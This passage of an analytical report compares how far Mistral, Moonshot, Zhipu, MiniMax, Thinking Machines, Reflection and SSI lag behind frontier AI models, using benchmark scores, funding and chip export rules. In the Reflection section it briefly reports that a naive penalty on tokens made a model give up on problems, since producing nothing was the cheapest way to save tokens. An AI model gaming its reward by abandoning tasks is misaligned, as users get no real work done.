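| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | – | at least 7 | €3 billion, September 2026 | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwells |

Mistral Large scored three points higher than Mixtral, but its lag was longer because both models were worse than GPT-4. The lag fell by eight months with Mistral Large 2, which was slightly better than GPT-4.

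*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the figures for Large 3's chips. Mistral says Large 4's chips are in its own European data centres. Samsung took part in the September 2026 round, which valued the company at more than €21 billion, according to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026).

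### Mistral and the other followers

The next table gives each lab's smallest and largest lag up to February 2026, measured continuously, including between releases. It treats the frontier as a straight line that has risen 15 ECI points a year since April 2024, so the figures differ somewhat from lags by release date. A negative number means the lab was ahead of the line.

| Lab | Smallest lag, in months | Largest lag, in months |
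|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

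Even the leaders were sometimes six or seven months behind, usually just before a new release. When each lab was furthest behind matters more than how widely its lag varied. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, were all furthest behind shortly before they came closest. DeepSeek's lag shrank by ten months when it released V3 and R1 within four weeks of each other. Mistral and Meta, by contrast, came closest in July 2024 and were furthest behind in the last month of the analysis.

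The 17.8-month figure probably overstates Mistral's lag. Epoch AI's June 2026 table has no score for any Mistral model released after June 2025, so it leaves out Medium 3.1 and Large 3. If Medium 3 still counts as its best model, Mistral was also about 17 months behind by release dates in mid-February 2026, and more than nine of those months had passed since Medium 3 came out. Large 3 may well have reduced the lag. But even if it was as good as DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out the same month, Mistral would still have been ten months behind in February.

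The other followers have also had trouble staying close. The table below gives their lags at release, calculated from the June 2026 scores.

| Lab | Mid-2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 | April to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2.8 (Grok 4) | 2.2 (Grok 4.20) | 8.3 (Grok 4.3) |
| DeepSeek | 5.3 (updated R1) | 7.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 8.5 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (Qwen3, July version) | 10.1 (Qwen 3.5 Plus) | 6.0 (Qwen3.7-Max) |

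The figure for Grok 4.20 is doubtful, since its ECI could be from 149 to 161 and its successor scored 149. DeepSeek fell steadily further behind the frontier, much as Mistral had a year earlier. Alibaba fell behind but recovered. Meta did too, with Muse Spark in April 2026, but only after replacing its team.

### How close is Mistral Large 4?

In June 2026, people on Reddit and X invented a Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat", with 30 trillion parameters and fake benchmark results. When Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October, it continued the joke by nicknaming the model "le Chonk", internet slang for a very fat cat. Large 4 has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Maier (2026) reports in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Mistral released the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

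The preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and ranked 64th of 225 models, 商傳媒 reported. Downing (2026) noted in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it was the best model from outside the United States and China, but that open models from Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher.

That ranking gives a minimum for the lag, which could be much longer. Moonshot's best model at the time was Kimi K3, which was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March 2026. If Large 4 was worse than Kimi K3, the frontier had passed its level by early March, and Large 4 was at least seven months behind at its preview. This assumes that the ECI would also rank Large 4 below Kimi K3.

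Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis changed its index so that 60% of the tests now have private questions or secret answers. Large 4's score fell from 38 to 25, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French press article. Eleven other models with open or promised weights also lost 12 to 16 points. The drop is therefore weak evidence about Mistral in particular, but it supports the earlier finding that public benchmarks overstate how capable open models are.

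Large 4 does better in the fields Mistral chose to emphasise. When Mistral compared the final version with other open models, Large 4 came first on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. It scored 19.7%, just ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 19.3%. In blind comparisons reported by Mistral, human graders preferred Large 4's code to Kimi K3's 64% of the time, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's 78% of the time.

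Large 4's cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. It scored 82% on a test of reproducing and patching real software flaws, higher than any other model. But Mistral acknowledges that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the result doesn't show that Large 4 is more capable than they are. On the broader Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis, Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 at 51%, behind Xiaomi's model at 56% and DeepSeek's at 57%.

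### Too little money, or a different aim?

The two common explanations for why Mistral fell behind are that it lacked the money and chips to keep up, and that it chose to build smaller models for European businesses, which care less about having the best model.

Mistral had less money than its American rivals. It raised about €1.1 billion in its first three rounds, whereas xAI raised $6 billion in a single round in May 2024 and had 100,000 GPUs running by September. By September 2026, Mistral had raised about €5.8 billion in total, roughly half of what SpaceX's AI unit invested in 2025 alone. Franzen reported that Mistral calls Large 4's hardware modest by the standards of the big American labs. Lample expects the model to improve as the company adds training capacity.

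DeepSeek is the main problem for this explanation. It had no outside investors and trained V3 on 2,048 chips, using about a sixth of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Mistral Large 2. When R1 came out in January 2025, Mistral's best model was about eight months behind. DeepSeek also had its parent's 10,000 older GPUs for experiments, and Mistral may have had nothing comparable. Still, a shortage of chips for the final training run can't be the whole reason for Mistral's lag. Mistral was also late with reasoning models. Its first, Magistral, came out in June 2025, nine months after OpenAI's o1-preview and almost five after R1.

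Mistral's 2025 releases fit the second explanation better. Small and medium models are cheaper to run, and companies can host them on their own servers. According to ChangeRadar, when Mistral retired the last version of Large 2 in May 2026, it pointed customers to Medium 3.5 rather than Large 3. This suggests that Mistral expected a good medium-sized model to be enough for many of them.

Mistral emphasizes control more than size. It says customers should be able to run and adapt a model under their own policies, and that losing access to one during a cyberattack is a security risk. It also offers a European service that it operates without other providers, and sells customers the training environment it used for Large 4. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, described the intended buyers as businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Such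 businesses might reasonably accept a model that is a year behind.

But Mistral says it wants to build "the world's most capable models" and release them openly. Mensch presented Large 4 as an answer to people who think Europe cannot compete in AI, and Lample told Franzen that still larger models would follow. Mistral built a model with a trillion parameters as soon as it had the hardware, so it probably had not chosen small models on principle.

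Critics accept that Large 4 is useful but don't think it has caught up. Maier calls it "Big, Open and Mid-Pack". LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026), a French trade press article, argues that the model could not rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and that its biggest flaw was the cost of running it. Mistral has since made the model more economical. On one coding test, the final version used 30% fewer output tokens than the preview and scored 13 percentage points higher.

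The two explanations are compatible, though the lack of money probably came first. Mistral could not afford clusters like xAI's in 2024, so it made sense to sell what it could build well, and demand from customers who wanted control let the business survive a long lag. That would explain both the small models of 2025 and the return to very large ones once Mistral had more chips. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek got so much further with so little in 2024, which seems to have depended more on research than on money.

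Mistral must have started training Large 4 by early August, since training took about two months. The €3 billion round closed in September, so Large 4 is not a test of what Mistral can do with the new money.

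## Slower arrivals: Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax were all training language models in 2023, the year Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek started. By Epoch AI's scores, Moonshot didn't come within six months of the frontier until January 2026, and Zhipu didn't until April. MiniMax hadn't done so by August.

### Moonshot: a popular chatbot, then better models

Moonshot launched its chatbot, Kimi, in October 2023. Kimi could process about 200,000 Chinese characters at once, roughly the length of a novel, and in March 2024 Moonshot began testing a version that could process 2 million. Few rivals offered anything similar, because processing long texts takes a lot of memory. People used Kimi to summarise reports and legal papers, and for that work it was more useful to fit the whole document into the model than to have a more capable model.

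The feature attracted users, which in turn attracted investors. In February 2024 a group led by Alibaba invested over $1 billion in Moonshot, part of it reportedly as cloud computing credit. Moonshot spent hundreds of millions of yuan on advertising that year, by outside estimates. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was also advertising a rival chatbot, Doubao, and had far more money to spend.

DeepSeek then released R1 and a phone app in January 2025. The app overtook Kimi within weeks, with hardly any advertising. Moonshot cut its own advertising, refocused on models and began releasing their weights. It had kept doing research, and had released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1.

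Kimi K2 followed in July 2025, 6.8 months behind the frontier, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion were active. Moonshot kept to that size until the following spring and improved the model with further training. K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, could reason at length and use tools as it worked. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one set of school competition math problems, compared with 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but 50.5% on a test of attacking known software flaws, compared with GPT-5's 65.6%.

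K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and was nearly three times as large, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Its router picks 16 experts out of 896 for each token, so only about 50 billion parameters are active. Moonshot also changed how information moves through the network in two ways:

- Kimi Delta Attention condenses what the model has read into a memory of fixed size, instead of a list that grows with every token.
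- Attention Residuals let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. In an ordinary network, each layer just adds its output to a running total. Moonshot had found in earlier experiments that the version used in K3 could match an ordinary model with 20% less training compute.

Moonshot says these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2.

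### How close was Kimi K3?

K3 surprised analysts, who had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, Fortune (2026) reported. A week before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cited that remark and noted that Moonshot had roughly 300 employees.

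Some observers concluded that China had closed the gap, or nearly closed it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report *China has caught up in frontier AI*. He argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks".

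Artificial Analysis (2026) provides evidence for that estimate. It gave K3 a score of 57 and rated it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were then seven and twelve weeks old. K3 was much further behind on other tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report on joint testing by the British and American governments' AI institutes, found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the best recent models.

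| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, ranked by users' votes | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| GDPval-AA, a rating for professional tasks | 1,668 | 1,760 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 157 | about 161 (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | about 39% | close to 90% for some |
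| Simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Moonshot's choice of tests favoured K3. The company published results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 pointed out that the list had no tests of cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics. Moonshot said at the launch that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

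K3 did well on at least one private test as well as on public ones. It came second to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's private test of long office projects.

The hacking results may also make K3 look weaker than it is in general. The Decoder suggested that K3 had learned partly from Claude's answers, and Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced questions about attacks. The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so K3 was compared with what those models can do rather than what ordinary customers get. Even so, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before, and the most reliable of them succeeded in six or seven out of ten.

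The sceptics' best argument is that K3 lagged in pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by thezvi, was pleasantly surprised by K3 but still estimated that its pretraining was about eight months behind the leaders', with its post-training closer. scaling01 adds that American labs test their models for longer before release, which could make the real gap another month longer, and that they were probably holding back stronger models.

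"Weeks" is a fair description of K3's lag in coding and office work, but four to six months fits the evidence better across all subjects. That still counts as near the frontier, though the lag could be longer, judging by the private benchmarks.

Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it has the same base model and differs mainly in that it was trained with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported an Artificial Analysis score of 55. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

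Moonshot was three points behind the leader in October, as it had been in July, although the index had changed scale in between. The new American models hadn't widened the gap on this measure. But these scores all predate Artificial Analysis's switch to mostly private tests, which hurt many open models' results.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro also scored higher than the best open models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek. The model's weights became public on 4 November. On 3 December, it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

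### Zhipu: public customers and American sanctions

Unlike Moonshot, which depended on a popular app, Zhipu sold mainly to companies and public bodies, often installing its models on their own machines. State funds from several Chinese cities invested in it. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025.

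In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which means nobody may supply the company with controlled American technology without a licence. The department said Zhipu's research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said the decision had no basis in fact.

Zhipu continued to make progress after the listing. It released GLM-4.5 in late July 2025, a year and a half after GLM-4, and then a new version every two to three months. The table compares these versions with Moonshot's, using Epoch AI's June 2026 scores. It leaves out GLM-4.5, which has no score.

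| Model | Release | ECI | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 141.0 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 143.8 | about 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.4 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 146.5 | 9.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.7 | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | June 2026 | 150.1 | 8.1 |
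| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 6.9 |

Moonshot's main models stayed five to seven months behind, so the lab kept pace with the frontier but did not gain on it. K2.7 Code is a specialised model, so it is a poorer guide to its progress. Zhipu was nine or ten months behind until February 2026, then gained four points in eight weeks. Zhipu's shortest lag is partly luck, because GLM-5.1 only just outscored GPT-5 Pro.

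CAISI's tests similarly put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cybersecurity with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open models during most of 2025.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 by more on a private test than on a public one. Zhipu had rated the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public set of software problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 87% for Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%.

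Zhipu has also moved some of its work to Chinese chips. It says GLM-5 can run on processors from Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and other Chinese makers. In January 2026 it also announced an image generator trained entirely on Huawei chips. Running a finished model on a new chip is much easier than training one on it, as DeepSeek had found. The newest GLM-5 model, GLM-5.4, came out on 23 November 2026. Zhipu built it on an existing model of 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

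### MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan

MiniMax divided its effort among more products than the other two. It makes Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and the Hailuo video generator. It had sold both for some time before its text models got much attention abroad. Such products brought in about 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

MiniMax also spent time on a design that it later dropped. Most layers of M1, a reasoning model released in June 2025, used a form of attention that needs less compute, so that the model could handle very long texts. MiniMax returned to ordinary attention for M2 that October because the other form had proved weaker at multi-step reasoning.

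M2 has 230 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's active count. That makes it cheap to run, and MiniMax kept the emphasis on price in later versions. In April 2026 M2.7 was among the models with the most ability for their cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Low prices helped MiniMax find customers, but M3, from June 2026, was still 9.8 months behind the frontier.

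StepFun kept training its own models but focused on ones that also handle images and sound, for use in cars and phones. Baichuan, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023 by the creator of the Sogou search engine, stopped competing on general-purpose models and turned to medical AI.

### Too few chips, or too many products?

One explanation for the slow arrivals is a shortage of chips, and the labs certainly had fewer than they wanted. In October 2023, a year after its first restrictions, the United States banned the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3. A lab founded that spring had only a few months to buy H800s legally and had to raise the money first, whereas DeepSeek already had its parent's money and cluster.

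The models that brought Moonshot and Zhipu close to the frontier didn't take much more computing than DeepSeek's. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 operations for K2 Thinking and 4.4 × 10^24 for GLM-4.5, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's pace, 2,048 H800s could have trained either model in about ten weeks. Moonshot had over $1 billion and cloud credits from February 2024, so it could probably have afforded a run of that size at least a year before K2. A shortage of computing would have slowed experiments too, but the final runs alone probably don't explain a delay of more than a year.

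The labs moved closer to the frontier in 2025, even though the US tightened its chip restrictions and added Zhipu to the Entity List that year. This is a second reason to doubt that chips were the main obstacle. The best counterargument is that the labs were renting chips abroad, so their actual supply could grow while their legal purchases shrank.

The other explanation is that the labs gave too much attention to consumer products. This fits Moonshot well, because it advertised a chatbot through 2024, changed course early in 2025, and released K2 about five months later. It also fits MiniMax, which kept its consumer business and remained the furthest behind. It fits Zhipu badly, because Zhipu was just as slow without a consumer product on the same scale. Adapting models for companies and public bodies, as Zhipu did, also takes up engineers' time, but so would almost any way of earning money.

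Even for Moonshot, nobody can tell from the dates how much of K2 came from the company's new priorities and how much from DeepSeek's papers, because both arrived within the same few weeks. DeepSeek published the design of V3 in December 2024, and Moonshot could not have based K2 on it before then. DeepSeek published its method for teaching R1 to reason in January 2025. Kimi k1.5 suggests that Moonshot had good researchers at work throughout, which makes the papers look more important.

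DeepSeek's publications explain why Moonshot and Zhipu both began to catch up in 2025, because they were the one change that reached both labs at about the right time. Distraction probably delayed Moonshot by some months, and scarce chips slowed experiments at all three labs, but neither explains why Moonshot and Zhipu began to catch up when they did.

### Rented chips abroad, and the rule of November 2026

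For years, American rules stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips but not from renting them in data centres abroad. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers providers outside China, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to close this route by requiring overseas data centres to get a licence before giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

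The six-month figure matches Moonshot's release record. K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule, K4 would have been due around January 2027, but Faisal says it may slip to the middle of that year.

Moonshot would fall further behind if it went longer between new models. K3 was 4.4 months behind at release. From the same starting point, Moonshot would be about ten months behind just before each release if it released a new model every six months, and more than 16 months behind if it released one a year. Updates such as K3.1 Pro can make up part of the difference because they reuse an existing base model, but they also need chips.

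Zhipu was already having difficulty with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, before the rule took effect. It had planned to release the model in November, and a source told The Business Times that American labs' defences against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. The rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, which suggests that Zhipu still depends on American chips to train its largest models, even if Chinese chips can run them afterwards.

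The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the outlook as bleak. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a lag of up to nine months. The average lag since 2023 has been seven months, so this would be a modest increase.

The rule also tests the chip explanation better than the events of 2025 did. If Moonshot and Zhipu lose their rented chips and keep releasing models at the old pace, it is very unlikely that a chip shortage held them back in 2023 and 2024. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the American labs made distillation more difficult in the same months.

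## Starting after 2023: new start-ups and restarts at Meta and Xiaomi

Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all started within about a month of GPT-4's release. Labs that started in 2024 or 2025 could copy more published methods and rent faster chips, but by then the leaders were improving much faster. For new companies, the leaders' faster progress seems to have mattered more so far. No start-up discussed here that was founded after 2023 has come within six months of the frontier. Meta did about ten months after it rebuilt its team, and Xiaomi may have too.

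### How long leaders keep their lead

GPT-4 led the ECI for a year, longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The next table gives the leads from August 2025 to April 2026, calculated from the June 2026 scores.

| Model | Took first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
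| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 49 |

GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead on 23 April. The six models before it had each led for 43 days on average, though some of the margins were too small to be certain that the lead had changed. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, beat GPT-5 by only half a point. OpenAI made five of the six and led for all but 23 of the 259 days. The best score rose by 11 points over that period.

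To be within six months of the frontier, a new model must outscore every model more than six months old. The table below shows how much the required score rose while each lab was working. It uses each lab's first near-frontier model or, for Thinking Machines and Reflection, its first large model.

| Lab and start date | Best ECI at the start | Model and release date | ECI it had to beat | Rise in the bar | ECI it got |
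|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, April 2023 | 126.2 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 126.2 | 0 | 127.5 |
| DeepSeek, c. April 2023 | 126.2 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 133.1 |
| Moonshot, March or April 2023 | 126.2 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 147.1 | 20.9 | 148.4 |
| Thinking Machines, c. February 2025 | 142.7 | Inkling, July 2026 | 154.7 | 12.0 | just over 148 |
| Meta's new lab, c. June 2025 | 147.1 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 150.5 | 3.4 | 154.6 |
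| Reflection, c. October 2025 | 150.5 | Beam, October 2026 | 157.9 | 7.4 | – |

The scores come from the June and August 2026 versions of Epoch AI's table, which can differ by a point or two, so only large gaps are meaningful.

Mistral only had to beat GPT-4, which was already out when Mistral started. No model overtook GPT-4 until April 2024, so any model better than GPT-4 would have counted as near-frontier until October 2024. A lab that started in April 2023 therefore had about 18 months to beat it. Moonshot did not beat GPT-4 by October 2024, so it had to build a model 21 points better.

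The frontier now rises by more than a point a month, so each delay raises the score a new lab must reach. Thinking Machines' Inkling scored about six points higher than the best model available when the lab started, which was half the gain it needed. The frontier rose only a little while Meta was building its model, mainly because Meta finished quickly.

### Thinking Machines: a model for customers to adapt

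Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab around February 2025. Before releasing its own model, the company built Tinker, a service for fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further on the user's own examples.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 17 months after the company was founded. According to its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and the company trained it from scratch. Pretraining used 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, about three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

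The company wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It recommended Inkling as a base for customers to adapt because the model handles many kinds of tasks and inputs. As a demonstration, staff asked Inkling to train itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training examples, ran the job on Tinker and tested the result.

Independent tests confirm that Inkling was far behind the leading models. In October it scored 25 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The best open-weight model, from Xiaomi, scored 46. Inkling did much better at building web apps. In a ranking based on blind comparisons by people, it was rated 1,257, just below GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,260, though Claude Sonnet 5 led with 1,333.

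Two weeks after Inkling, the company released a smaller model, Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports performance comparable to Inkling's, and the smaller model scored one point higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Inkling-Small is just over a quarter of Inkling's size, so the first Inkling was probably inefficient for its size.

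Inkling 2 Small followed on 5 November, with 594 billion parameters and 17 billion active. It scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, which had switched to the stricter, mostly private tests nine days earlier, so the rise from 25 to 31 probably understates the improvement. The company credits more efficient pretraining and one large reinforcement learning run that included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. In many of them, a second AI system judged how the model had approached the problem as well as whether its code worked.

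Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares the model with other labs' models on six tests of coding and automated research. Inkling 2 Small beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 on three and lost on the other three. It beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on only one of the five tests that both took. Kimi K3's overall score matched the frontier level of March 2026, so a model equal to K3 would have been eight months behind in November. That would improve on Inkling's 11 months, but Thinking Machines ran the comparison itself, and coding is K3's strongest subject.

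The newest model, Inkling 2 Mini, is smaller still. It came out on 20 November, has 26.4 billion parameters and can run on a single workstation, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*. It sends each token through its middle 12 layers three times, so it gets the effect of a deeper network without storing more parameters. Spending its second year on models like this suggests that Thinking Machines was not only trying to catch OpenAI. It wants models that customers can afford to adapt, and that choice partly explains its lag.

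### Reflection: from coding agents to open models

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind and founded Reflection AI in March 2024. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

Reflection's founders did not at first plan to train a large model. According to *美国版 DeepSeek 交卷了* (黄天媛, 2026), they had bet that reinforcement learning would turn chatbots into agents that write software, and that Western companies would keep releasing strong open models that Reflection could use as a starting point.

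The first bet succeeded, but the second failed. After DeepSeek-V3 came out, Chinese open models pulled ahead of Western ones. Reflection waited a few months for an American company to respond, then decided to train its own model.

It announced the change in October 2025, along with $2 billion of new funding, and unveiled its first model, Beam, 12 months later, on 5 October 2026. The true interval is longer, perhaps by several months, because the company made the decision before announcing it. Counted from the company's founding, the interval is 31 months.

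Money was plentiful by then. Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion and grew from roughly 60 people to 230 in under a year, according to FutureSearch. In June 2026, Reflection agreed to rent chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre for $150 million a month from July until 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Over the full term, Reflection would pay $6.3 billion, more than it has raised so far, though either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice.

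Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning took another four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reported that the model made more than 100 million attempts at practice problems in that time. Reinforcement learning used about 7 million GPU-hours, compared with 2.7 million on slower chips for DeepSeek-V3's whole pretraining run.

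Reflection used the practice to make Beam brief as well as capable. Customers pay for each token, so a model that costs twice as much per token but needs a third as many is cheaper to use. Reflection therefore penalized unnecessary tokens during training. Antonoglou told Marshall that doing this naively produces a model that gives up on the problem, because writing nothing is the easiest way to save tokens. His remedy was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, enough for the model to learn to solve the problem briefly.

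Artificial Analysis expected Beam to be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of ability. Antonoglou said Beam also compared well with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but Reflection's chart of scores and token use does not include DeepSeek.

Beam's scores are more modest. In Reflection's own tests, Beam was about level with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). A Korean summary of the results, *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), found that Beam trailed GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on every test for which Reflection gave both scores. It also trailed Kimi K3 on all but one and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on seven of nine. Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, tenth among open-weight models.

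Beam has no ECI score, but GLM-5.2 was about seven to nine months behind the frontier in June 2026. If Beam was as good as GLM-5.2, it was ten to twelve months behind when it came out, a lag similar to Inkling's.

Reflection hopes to sell to companies and governments that want to run their own AI but can't or won't use a Chinese model. It has agreements with the US energy and defence departments, and plans a data centre in South Korea with the retailer Shinsegae. These customers may accept a weaker model, but Reflection still aims to close the gap in ability with Chinese open models, which Beam hasn't done yet.

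Reflection may not stay independent for long. Nvidia, which has a stake of about $800 million, was in early talks in October to buy the company or invest more, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026).

### Safe Superintelligence: no model after 30 months

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) describes safe superintelligence as the company's only goal and only product. The founders said they wanted to "scale in peace", without releasing products along the way or competing on leaderboards.

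They have kept to that, and thirty months after its founding SSI has no public model. FutureSearch reported that it also had no papers or products as of October.

Investors have been patient with SSI, valuing it at $32 billion in 2025, and by August 2026 it had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In July 2026 it also gained access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

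No SSI model appeared, although a release looked likely for a few weeks in August. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to launch its first model that month. Then Martin Casado, a partner at one of SSI's backers, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year, but he didn't name the developer.

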